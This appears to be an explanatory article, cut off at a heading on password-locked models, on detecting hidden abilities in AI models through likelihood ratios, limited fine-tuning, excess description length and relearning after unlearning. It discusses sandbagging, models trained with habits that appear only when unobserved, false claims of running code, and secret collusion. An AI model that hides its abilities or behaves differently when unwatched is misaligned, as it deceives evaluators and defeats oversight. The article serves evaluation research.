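# Confirming hidden abilities in AI models by predicting and checking their consequences

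## What a latent capability is and what makes a trace evidence of one

A latent capability is an ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. For example, a model might be able to find security flaws in software but fail whenever someone simply asks it to. Companies and governments test what a model can do before they decide how to release it and with what safeguards, so it matters if the tests miss an ability. Since ordinary answers do not reveal a latent capability, researchers work out what else would be true of the model if it had the ability, and then check whether it is.

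Most of this work concerns large language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. The weights start out random. A training program runs the model on an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After a very large number of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In one common variant, the program gives each of the model's own answers a score, called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

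A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its internal activity consists of the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from a prompt to its output, so it differs from prompt to prompt. Researchers with full access to a model can record and alter both the weights and the activity, but they cannot look up an ability in either because the numbers are not labeled.

Training does not force a model to show everything it can do. Training on raw text favours likely continuations, so a model that can spell well will still tend to continue a badly spelled letter with more bad spelling. Fine-tuning can widen the gap between what a model can do and what it does, for instance by making it decline requests it could carry out.

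### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what a person or an animal is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A bored pupil, for example, performs below her competence. A latent capability is competence without the matching performance. The standard demonstration that latent capabilities exist comes from rats in a maze.

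The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the experiment in 1930. A textbook chart of their data, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, shows the daily errors of three groups of rats. The first group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, and their errors fell steadily. The second group never found food and kept making many errors. The third group ran the maze without food for ten days and found food from day 11 onwards, and their errors dropped sharply on day 12. Tolman concluded that these rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze before they found any food there, and he called this latent learning.

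The main evidence is how fast the late-fed rats improved. The rats fed from the start took many days to learn the maze, which shows roughly how quickly a rat learns it when food drives the learning. A rat that improves abruptly after one rewarded run must already have known most of the layout, because it could not have learned it from the meal. In AI researchers' terms, the food was elicitation (bringing out an ability that is already there) and not teaching (giving an ability that was missing). The never-fed rats had walked the same corridors for just as long, so on Tolman's account they should have had a map too, even though their scores never showed it.

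Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They had six models answer mathematics problems and trained each model on its own answers, without checking whether the answers were right. Then they began rewarding correct answers. Models with the unrewarded phase finished 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points ahead of models that had rewards throughout, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The parallel to Tolman is loose, because his late-fed rats showed little sign of learning until the food arrived, whereas all six models already scored higher on average after the unrewarded phase. The comparison also uses each model's best average score, so a lead of half a point does not mean much.

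During the unrewarded phase, an eight-billion-weight Llama model went from 23.0% to 64.4% correct on a set of grade-school word problems. The training in that phase included no information about which answers were correct, so it is hard to see how the model could have learned much arithmetic from it. Before that training, the model had also scored only about half as well as a smaller model from a closely related release, which got 45.6%. The low initial score probably had more to do with how the model was answering than with what it could work out.

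The central difficulty is that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score. If a model gets a tenth of the questions right on a chemistry test, it may not know the chemistry, it may have misread the format, or its fine-tuning may have taught it to decline such questions. It may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on an evaluation to conceal that ability. Running the same test with more questions gives a more precise estimate of the score but doesn't show which explanation is correct. To find out, a researcher needs an observation that would differ depending on which explanation is true.

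### Traces and likelihood ratios

A trace is an observable consequence that a latent capability would have and that is unlikely without it. The abrupt improvement on day 12 is a trace because a rat without a map would hardly ever show it. If a model has hidden knowledge of chemistry, it will probably write grammatical sentences about chemistry, but those sentences are not a trace because a model without that knowledge will probably write them too.

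The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the trace if the model has the ability, divided by the probability of the trace if the model lacks it. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a degree of belief, is at its simplest when one writes it with odds. (The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.) The rule is then a single multiplication:

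odds after seeing the trace = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a researcher gives a probability of 0.2, before any test, that a model has a certain latent capability. She picks a trace that would appear with probability 0.9 if the model had the capability and 0.05 if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18. If she runs the test and the trace appears, her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

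Counting gives the same answer and may be easier to trust. Among 1,000 models like this one, we would expect 200 to have the ability, given the prior probability of 20%, and 180 of those to show the trace. The other 800 lack the ability, but we would expect 40 of them to show the trace anyway. So 220 models show the trace, and 180 of them, or 82%, have the ability.

The counts also give the probability that a model has the ability if the trace fails to appear. The trace is absent in 20 models that have the ability and 760 that lack it, so the probability falls from 0.2 to 20/780, or just under 0.03. This test is informative whether or not the trace appears, but not every test is. A trace with probabilities of 0.09 in models that have the ability and 0.005 in models that lack it has the same likelihood ratio of 18, so its presence is equally strong evidence. But it is usually absent even in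 models that have the ability, so its absence only lowers the probability from 0.2 to about 0.19. A test that rarely detects a dangerous ability is nearly useless for showing that a model lacks it, however rarely the test raises a false alarm.

The starting probability also matters. With a prior of 0.01, the same trace and the same ratio of 18 raise the probability to only about 0.15. The evidence is as strong as before, because it multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the ability is still improbable.

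The denominator of the ratio is usually harder to establish than the numerator, because it is much easier to argue that a model with the ability would behave in some way than to make sure that a model without it would not. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has built an account of evidence around this second probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), she counts a test of a hypothesis as severe to the extent that the hypothesis is unlikely to pass it if the hypothesis is false. A good trace provides a severe test in this sense. The most convincing source for both probabilities is a set of models whose abilities the researcher already knows because she built them to have or lack the ability in question.

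### Prediction and accommodation

Bayes' rule has no term for who thought of the hypothesis or the trace, or when. Yet most people feel that this history matters, and philosophers of science have argued about whether it does for almost two centuries.

*State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) uses three imaginary scientists to illustrate the intuition that successful predictions give a theory extra support. The first derives a new result from her theory, then runs an experiment that confirms it. The second runs the experiment first and alters her theory to fit. The third does the same as the second, but in secret, then publicly predicts the result and obtains it again. The third scientist seems to be claiming support she does not have, which makes sense only if fitting a theory to a result supports it less than predicting the result would have.

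In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if it fits them and was designed to, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. The discovery of Neptune involved both. Newton's theory, applied to the planets then known, gave the wrong orbit for Uranus, so the astronomers Adams and Leverrier proposed that there was another planet. Their hypothesis accommodated the orbit of Uranus and predicted a planet at a certain place in the sky, where observers then found it. Likewise, a researcher who sees a model fail a test in an odd way and proposes a hidden ability to explain it has accommodated the failure. If her hypothesis also implies something correct about a test she didn't use in forming it, she has a prediction.

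In *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, Syrjänen (2022) starts the history, as is usual, with William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell wrote in 1840 that when a theory correctly predicts facts of a different kind from those used to make it, we can be certain it is true, because such a coincidence could not be an accident. Mill replied in 1843 that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not give them much weight. Neither developed the point at length.

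In the twentieth century Imre Lakatos made novelty a condition of scientific progress. On his early definition, a new theory had to predict a fact that previous knowledge made improbable or even ruled out, so facts that scientists already knew when the theory appeared could not support it. Mercury's orbit is a counterexample. It slowly turns in a way that Newton's theory could not fully account for. Astronomers had known this for decades when general relativity explained it, yet it is widely regarded as excellent evidence for general relativity. Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that a fact's novelty depends on its role in constructing the theory. If Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit to build general relativity, the orbit is novel evidence for it, however old the observations. Most of the later literature has adopted this criterion, called use-novelty. It allows old records of an AI model's behaviour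 to confirm a hypothesis about a latent capability, as long as nobody used them to form the hypothesis.

One problem with use-novelty is that it makes the strength of the evidence depend on the theorist's hopes and intentions, which do not seem like the kind of thing that could make her theory more or less likely to be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory entails a result as a matter of logic, not because of anyone's intentions. It is therefore a mistake to defend use-novelty by arguing that if nobody arranged a theory's fit with the data, only the theory's truth can explain that fit. We do need to explain how the theorist came to hold a theory that entails the result.

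The philosopher Roger White built his defence of prediction on that observation in 2003. He considers two explanations of why a theorist selected a theory that entails a certain datum. One is that she designed the theory to entail it, which makes the case an accommodation. The other is that her way of selecting theories was reliably aimed at the truth, so that she had a good chance of arriving at a true one. White compares her to an archer. If she did not design the theory around the datum, then her hitting it is evidence of good aim, since a bad archer would probably have missed. If she did design it, she was going to hit the datum with good aim or bad. In terms of likelihood ratios, her success is then about equally probable either way, the ratio is close to 1, and the success shows next to nothing about her aim. (White's subject is theories, but people can also design a machine-learning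 model to fit a datum, by training it.)

Syrjänen collects several good objections to White's argument, including that scientists are supposed to assess theories rather than theorists, and that nobody has a clear way of deciding whether a theorist's reliability is 0.8 or 0.6. John Worrall adds the case of someone who correctly predicts nine earthquakes in a row. Worrall argues that this confirms her theory of earthquakes directly, so there is no need to consider her reliability as a theorist. That seems right when the theory can be inspected. White's argument is stronger when part of the reasoning is hidden, as it tends to be when a researcher has a hunch about how a model works and cannot fully explain why.

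In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, someone writes down the results of 100 coin tosses in advance, and the first 99 turn out exactly as written. Most of us would now bet on her prediction for the hundredth. The probability of getting 99 tosses right by luck is (1/2)^99, less than one in 10^29, so it is far more likely that she has some reliable method. We would not bet on her guess if she had watched the first 99 tosses and copied them down before guessing the last. Marc Lange varies the example so that the tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. A guess about the hundredth toss then looks equally good whether the person predicted the first 99 or copied them down. Lange concludes that the successful prediction in Maher's case was a sign of a hidden connection among the tosses, so prediction adds little when the connection is already obvious.

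### Overfitting

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave an account in 2004 that is easier to apply, because they identify a specific way accommodation can go wrong, which statisticians call overfitting. Real data contain noise, and a complicated enough formula can fit every point in a data set. Such a formula fits the measurement errors along with the real pattern, so it does badly on new points.

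Hitchcock and Sober imagine two modellers. Penny fits a curve to part of a data set and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie has the whole data set from the start and fits her curve to all of it. Whose curve should we trust with new data? It depends on what else we know. If the two of them arrive at the same curve, there is obviously nothing to choose between them. If we can see both curves, we can compare them with a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict:

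score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting curve) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so adding a parameter improves the score only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Once we have the scores, the history of the curves no longer matters. If we know that both women used Akaike's formula to choose their curves, we should prefer Annie's, because she had more data. If both ran their curves through every point they had, we should prefer Penny's, because she cannot have overfitted points she had not yet seen. We should also prefer Penny's if we don't know how either woman chose her curve, because her successful predictions are then our only evidence that either of them avoided overfitting.

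On this account, prediction is valuable because it rules out adjusting a hypothesis to fit the results. A hypothesis about a latent capability also has adjustable parts, such as which prompts should unlock the ability or how much training that should take. When a researcher settles these after seeing the results, an outsider can rarely count them or compute a score. The outsider is then in the same position as we are when we know nothing about how Penny and Annie worked, so a correct prediction is very useful to him, ideally one the researcher recorded before the test (preregistration).

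### The case against prediction

The doubters have a stronger case than Mill's remark suggests. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has an independent reason for it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger. A pure guess gains nothing from being made before the data are in. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, Keynes's point is that hypotheses proposed before the data tend to have better prior odds than those proposed afterward, though the likelihood ratio can be the same.

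There are also accommodations that nobody would object to. In Colin Howson's example, an urn contains an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws a large number of tickets, putting each one back, and proposes that the proportion in the urn is close to the proportion in her draws. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though she built it entirely from them. In a simpler example from Mayo, a teacher adds up a class's exam scores, divides by the number of students, and hypothesizes that the result is the class average. The hypothesis fits the scores by construction, but it has still passed as severe a test as there could be, because it would not fit if it were false. In both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on how easily a false hypothesis could have come to fit the data, and knowing that someone used the data to build the hypothesis is not enough to determine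 this.

Syrjänen would judge a theory by how well the theory itself performs in implying results, for instance by how specific its implications are and how much they cover, rather than by whether its predictions are novel. He grants that accommodation invites overfitting and hunting through data for patterns, but he holds that predictions have problems of their own, and that more accommodated data could often outweigh a modest advantage for prediction. He also argues that a spectacular prediction can come true without the theory behind it being true. Science is a competition in which many people make many attempts over a long time, so some of them will make a striking prediction that succeeds even though they are wrong about the world. If a thousand groups each try a long shot with a chance of one in a thousand, the odds are better than even that at least one succeeds, and that is the group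 we hear about. The same could happen with tests of AI models, where many researchers try many ideas and the failures mostly go unpublished.

Dellsén goes further and argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own. A scientist already committed to a hypothesis has a motive to fake or massage data in its favour, but nobody can have faked data to suit a hypothesis that was proposed later. Learning that a hypothesis accommodates its data should therefore make us more confident that the data are accurate, and so more confident in the hypothesis. Dellsén thinks prediction can still have a separate advantage. Which advantage is greater depends on whether we have more reason to worry that the hypothesis was adjusted to fit the data or that the data were adjusted to fit the hypothesis. Both worries seem reasonable when a company tests its own product. Test records made before anyone had proposed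 a particular hidden ability can't have been faked to support that proposal, though they may have other flaws.

Most philosophers in the debate now hold some version of weak predictivism, the view that predicting a result is better than explaining it afterwards when, and because, the prediction is a sign of something else, such as a hypothesis that nobody has overfitted. A researcher who reports a successful prediction therefore gives a reason to trust her likelihood ratio. The prediction does not make the ratio larger, so a trace that half of all models would show anyway is still weak evidence, even if she predicted it years ago.

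### Signature testing

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have long faced the question of what kind of behaviour makes a good trace, since they cannot ask their subjects how they solved a problem. A crow that gets food out of a tube may understand how the tube works, or it may have hit on a rewarding movement and repeated it. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this the many-to-one mapping problem, because different cognitive processes can produce the same behaviour. They contrast success testing, which checks whether the subject solves the problem, with signature testing, which looks mainly for errors, biases and other patterns in how the subject processes information. They recommend signature testing for both animals and machines.

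Errors can reveal more than correct answers about how someone solves a problem. Suppose a pupil answers 26 to 52 − 38, and 35 to 71 − 46. Both wrong answers result from subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. After a few more answers like these, a teacher knows quite precisely what the pupil is doing, because hardly any other process would produce that pattern of errors. Correct answers would have left more possibilities open, since a pupil can get them by understanding subtraction, remembering the answers or copying from a neighbour. All three make success probable, so success has a likelihood ratio near 1 between any two of them.

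The approach can also provide evidence of a latent capability when the model fails the test. For example, a model might take a test of 20 questions with four options each and always pick the option after the correct one, returning to the first option when the correct one is last. It would score zero. A model guessing at random would produce this pattern with a probability of (1/4)^20, which is less than one in a trillion, and it is hard to think of a way to produce it without identifying the correct answers. This calculation assumes that the tester had the pattern in mind beforehand. Twenty answers contain a great many possible patterns, so a tester who searches them afterwards for any regularity has a good chance of finding one.

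## How little training brings an ability out

Tolman's rats that were first fed late in the experiment then improved too fast to have learned the maze from a single meal. AI researchers look for similarly fast improvement in models. If a model already has an ability, very little training should bring it out, while a model without the ability should need much more.

Someone with a few examples and a rented computer might be able to bring out a latent ability. If the model lacks the ability, they have to supply the missing knowledge themselves, which usually takes far more data. Test scores before and after training can be the same in both cases, so researchers need a good way to measure how much training the improvement took.

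### Training a handful of weights

One measure of how little training is needed is the number of weights that training may change. Fine-tuning often adjusts millions or billions of them. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights and recovered up to half of the performance gap between models that had only their original training on raw text and fully fine-tuned models. For example, if full fine-tuning raised a model's score from 20% to 80%, recovering half the gap would mean a score of 50%. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95% of the gap. The relationship followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve and held across task formats, subjects, and model sizes and families, including models that reason at length before they answer.

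A rough calculation shows why this suggests that training elicited an existing ability. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits of information, about as much as 400 characters of plain text. That is too little space to teach arithmetic to someone who has never seen a number, but plenty to tell someone who already knows arithmetic to use it.

However, the gap is measured against full fine-tuning, so it excludes any abilities that full fine-tuning fails to bring out. A model trained only on raw text also often fails a test because it doesn't answer in the required format, so part of the recovered half may come from learning that format.

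Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied the same idea to behaviours, meaning things a model can do but rarely does. They trained five copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to have a bad habit, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Each had a control without the habit. Ten prompting tricks brought out the habit at indistinguishable rates in the copies and their controls. The researchers then trained both on 450 examples that showed the habit openly, while changing only a random 5% of the trainable weights. In all five pairs, the copy with the hidden habit then showed it more strongly than its control. When they trained too few weights, neither model learned anything, and when they trained too many, the control caught up.

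They also tried it on habits nobody had put there on purpose. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier automated search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. When training was limited to 5% of the trainable weights, the false claims reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

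No fixed share of weights seems to mark a hidden behaviour. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express distress in long conversations, and recovering this behaviour took 15–25% of the weights in one comparison but only 5% in another. The evidence comes from the contrast with controls. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or finds one that isn't there, so nobody can yet calculate a likelihood ratio for it.

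### A few examples, or none

Another measure is the number of training examples. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on 1,000 samples brought a model's reasoning up to the level of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It argues that the model had already gained the ability to reason from its original training, and that the samples only taught it to set out its reasoning in explicit steps. This is plausible, but the number of examples doesn't measure how much they contain, and a thousand worked solutions can add up to a great deal of text.

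*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* makes a better case because it includes a comparison. The experimenters fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on as few as 29 worked solutions from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. The version with 32 billion weights recovered a substantial part of the reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of solutions they had not seen. So the 29 solutions cannot have contained everything a model needs to reason, and the largest version must have contributed something the smaller ones lacked. That could be an existing ability to reason, but it could also partly be a greater talent for learning from few examples. Separating the two explanations would require a large model known to lack the ability to reason.

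An ability can be brought out even without training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested base models, which have had only the original training on text. Fixing the first two tokens (words or pieces of words) of a base model's answer could bring its performance close to that of a counterpart fine-tuned with rewards (reinforcement learning). The weights did not change, so the model learned nothing permanent, and two tokens are too little text to convey how to solve a problem. It is hard to see what the cue could have done except elicit an ability that was already there.

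### Measuring training in bits

Counting training examples or trained weights doesn't reliably measure how much a model learned, because an example can be one word or ten pages long, and the same hundred weights may absorb a lot of information or almost none. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how much useful information a model takes from its training data. They call this quantity the excess description length (EDL).

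The loss is the usual measure of a model's error on one example. In bits, it is −log₂(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 1 bit if p is 1/2, 2 bits if p is 1/4, and zero if p is 1.

Suppose Alice has a list of questions with their answers, Bob has only the questions, and Alice wants to send Bob the answers in as few binary digits (bits) as possible. They have identical copies of a model. When the model gives the right answer a high probability, Alice can use a very short code for it, and with an efficient code the average length in bits equals the average loss. After each answer, they both train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical and the next answer usually takes fewer bits. The total number of bits needed to send the answers is the sum of the losses, each measured before the model trains on that example.

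Some of that cost has nothing to do with learning. Even the finished model is not certain of every answer, so sending the answers to n new questions would still cost n times its average loss on questions it has not seen. Subtracting this leaves the part that the model absorbed:

EDL = (sum of the n losses, each before training on that example) − n × (final test loss)

In a hypothetical case, a model with a latent ability is trained on 100 yes/no questions and finishes with a test loss of 0.1 bits per question, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.93 for the right answer. It guesses on the first three questions, with a loss of 1 bit each, and then has a loss of 0.1 bits on each of the other 97. These losses add up to 3 × 1 + 97 × 0.1 = 12.7 bits. The finished model would have a total loss of 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits on 100 new questions, so the EDL is the difference, 2.7 bits.

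A model without the ability also starts with a loss of 1 bit, but its loss falls in a straight line and reaches 0.1 bits only at the hundredth question. Its average loss is 0.55 bits, so the total over the hundred questions is 55 bits and the EDL is about 45 bits. This model absorbed almost 17 times as much information as the other one, although both started and finished with the same performance.

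If the answers were coin flips, each would take 1 bit to encode however long the training went on. The trained model would still have a loss of 1 bit, so the EDL would be 100 − 100 = 0. Long training doesn't raise the EDL if the model learns nothing. The EDL would also be zero for a model that already answered well before training, because its loss would be 0.1 throughout. A low EDL therefore suggests a latent ability only when performance has improved a lot.

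As the amount of data grows, the EDL per example falls in the latent case but rises in the taught case. In the latent case, the EDL reaches 2.7 bits at the third example and then stops growing, so the EDL per example falls from 0.9 bits after three examples to 0.027 after a hundred. In the taught case, stopping training after 50 questions would give a loss of about 0.55 and an EDL of about 11 bits, or about 0.22 bits per example, compared with 0.45 after 100 questions.

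Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a model of tasks that consist of many separate pieces. For someone learning 50 irregular verbs, the first few examples help little with new questions, because most of those will be about other verbs. As the learner sees more verbs, they can answer more of the new questions, but eventually further examples mostly repeat verbs they already know. Donoway and colleagues calculate that the EDL per example peaks when the number of examples is about 1.8 times the number of pieces, which is around the 90th example for the 50 verbs.

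### Elicitation and teaching compared

*Bits That Count* (2026) measures EDL in real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large fraction of the best performance a model could reach.

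Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments that tested the same predictions on Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. When training elicited an ability, the EDL per token fell steadily as the data set grew, but when training taught one, it first rose, as in the invented case. Shuffling the answers at random brought the EDL close to zero, as expected.

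In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. After this training, the target task required only elicitation instead of teaching, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they knew it was present, which makes this better evidence than a comparison between two models that may differ in many other ways.

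The experiments are also relevant to the finding that training a handful of weights can bring out an ability. To save computing power, developers often train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. An adapter performs about as well as full fine-tuning until it has to learn too much information for its size. Donoway and colleagues put this limit at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for eliciting an existing ability and above 1 bit for teaching a new one. They have no theory that predicts these values.

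### What can distort the count

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as on the model. Suppose a training program adjusts the weights in much smaller steps, so that the latent ability in the invented case takes 30 examples to appear instead of three. The losses now add up to 30 × 1 + 70 × 0.1 = 37 bits and the EDL is 27, although the model is the same. EDLs can be compared reliably only when the training procedure is the same. The theory also covers only training on correct answers. Donoway and colleagues have not extended it to reinforcement learning, which companies use for much of their reasoning training.

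The format of the answers causes a different error. If every answer in the training set begins with "The answer is", a model learns this within a few examples and its loss drops sharply. A researcher could mistake this early gain for a sign of latent ability, when the model has learned only how to begin a sentence. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer itself, or teaching the format separately beforehand. Leaked benchmark questions can also make a model improve suspiciously fast.

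A single example can greatly narrow down what a task requires, even if its answer is only yes or no. If a model gives equal probability to eight possible rules for a task, and only the correct rule implies "yes" for a certain question, then the model gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. Learning that the answer is "yes" therefore provides 3 bits of information and leaves only one rule. Donoway and colleagues give a simpler example. A correct response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which kind of response the task requires.

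Before training, the model with eight rules could apply the right rule as well as the seven wrong ones, but it had no information about which one the task required. It seems reasonable to call the training elicitation when there are few candidate rules and the model can already apply all of them. The term fits less well as the list grows, because finding the right rule among a billion is a large part of what we normally mean by learning it.

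A new ability can also take few bits to learn. EDL averages over all the questions in a test, so a rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of the questions lowers the average loss by only 0.02 bits. A model could learn something entirely new and important about that 2% and still have a low EDL. Some tasks are also so easy that models without the ability learn them fast, so each task needs a comparison with a model known to lack the ability.

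### Relearning what a model was meant to forget

Machine unlearning is training intended to make a model behave as if it had never seen part of its data, such as material about making weapons. If the model then stops giving the unwanted answers, it may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal. The speed of relearning is another trace that can help distinguish the two. If the knowledge is gone, the model should need as much training to acquire it again as a model that never had it.

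*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested this with facts that no model could have met before. Kaleem invented 156 people, assigned each a birthplace from a list of 12 cities, and taught 108 of the birthplaces to two small models, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. Kaleem then used several unlearning methods to try to remove 48 of those 108 facts. For comparison, Kaleem trained some models without the 48 facts and made others in which the facts were certainly still present. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in this second group unlearning could change only the upper layers. The lower layers still computed exactly the same numbers as before, so they kept whatever they had encoded about the birthplaces.

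Answers to ordinary questions about the birthplaces barely distinguished these suppressed models from the never-taught ones. Kaleem expresses the difference as AUROC. If you pick one of the 48 people at random from each of two models' results, AUROC is the probability that the first model has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The values were between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 means that the scores do not separate the models.

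The relearning test did separate them. Kaleem retrained each model on half of the 48 people and measured how much it improved on the other half. Deeb and Roger had recovered forgotten facts in a similar way in 2024. The invented birthplaces follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one person's birthplace from another's, and improvement on the untrained half has to come from something the model had retained. The suppressed models scored 0.65 to 0.80 against a never-taught model.

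The results were less clear for two real unlearning methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability than before, and representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted material in a random direction. After either method, probes trained to read the birthplaces from Qwen3's internal activity did about as badly as on a never-taught model. But the models still relearned faster than a never-taught one, with an AUROC of 0.82 for RMU and 0.58 to 0.61 for NPO. On GPT-2, the AUROC values for NPO were 0.69 and 0.61.

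The RMU result is strong evidence that the facts survived. The lower NPO values are weaker evidence than they look, because with 48 people per model, chance would often move the AUROC by about 0.06. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model of each type, so we don't know how much two such models would differ. Still, the AUROC for NPO was above 0.5 every time.

The outputs were another sign that the models still had information about the birthplaces. The never-taught GPT-2 typically gave a person's true birthplace a probability of about 1 in 8,000. After NPO, the typical probability was less than 1 in 100 trillion. Some of this drop was general damage, since NPO also made the answers much less probable for people the models had never learned about, but the drop was larger for the forgotten people. A model with no information about someone's birthplace cannot single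 out the right city and make it less probable than the others. This inference would fail if NPO had made all 12 cities equally improbable for the forgotten people.

Forgotten material can return even after harmless-looking training. Earlier work mostly attributed this to training on a related topic, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes it to similar syntax. On this account, sentences built like the forgotten ones can bring the forgotten content back even if they are about something else. Similar syntax may explain how the suppression is undone, but it cannot supply a missing fact, such as someone's birthplace. If a model recovers an arbitrary fact that the new training did not contain, the fact must have been in its weights. Relearning is much weaker evidence of stored knowledge when the model could have inferred the answer from the new examples.

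### When training fails to bring an ability out

When a model still performs badly on a dangerous task after being fine-tuned on it, people who assess dangerous abilities often want to conclude that it will not perform well after release. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out what would have to be true for this conclusion to follow.

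Its analysis separates two dangers. The first is that a malicious person might modify or prompt a model to get something harmful out of it. A developer can put an upper limit on this danger by hiring a team to try the same thing, provided the team has more skill and time than the people it stands in for. The second is that something the model meets after release might prompt behaviour that the tests never did. This danger is harder to put a limit on, and a sandbagging model is the clearest case of it.

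The argument for using fine-tuning against that second danger has two steps. First, a model that would underperform on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, so the training works against the underperformance. Second, this training succeeds in removing it. Either step can fail, but Redwood Research finds the second fairly plausible for sandbagging, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule and developers already remove refusals with very few examples.

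Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the rest. If one of the test tasks is to collude secretly with other AI systems, and the model underperforms only on that task, the training doesn't address the underperformance. The developer could make the training tasks more like the test tasks, but then the model may learn the ability from the training. Redwood thinks that even GPT-2 could learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt, so seeing a model do this after training is very little evidence of what it could do before. The developer needs training tasks similar enough to the test tasks to elicit the ability but different enough not to teach it, and such tasks may not exist.

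The training examples may also be worse than what the model can do, because human demonstrations show human strategies and a model's best strategy may be quite different. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent that learned to work like the humans might do worse than it would using its own strategy. Demonstrations are also expensive, so a developer may have too few of them. Redwood worries more about such "boring failures" than about a model that deliberately interferes with its own training.

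Models may also be able to recognise their own writing. A model could then imitate good demonstrations during training and still perform badly when it writes an answer from scratch. One remedy is to insert human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, so that it cannot tell which kind of text comes next. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it can strengthen only the strategies that a model tries, so it will miss the best one if the model never tries it. A person could suggest strategies and check that the model follows them, if they can think of the right ones.

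Training may be unable to bring out some abilities. Redwood imagines a model that can learn over a month of continuous work, an ability it acquired by extending what it learned to do over days. Developers might be unable to train a model over such long periods, so they could not use training to bring the ability out if the model withheld it.

Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often elicitation fails. Redwood recommends building models that deliberately underperform and checking whether fine-tuning restores their abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), using models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If fine-tuning worked on several kinds of underperformance, that would support the argument for it, although a model that came to sandbag without anyone intending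 it might do so by a different mechanism. Such experiments can also only check whether fine-tuning restores performance that the researchers have already seen the model reach.

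## Finding an ability that a model holds back

A sandbagging model's score understates what it can do. To test which methods expose this, researchers need sandbagging models whose full ability they already know, and they usually make them by password-locking. A password-locked model performs well only when its prompt contains a set string, the password. The model's builders use the password to measure the hidden ability, then see how much of it testers can recover without being given the password.

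### What unlocks a password-locked model

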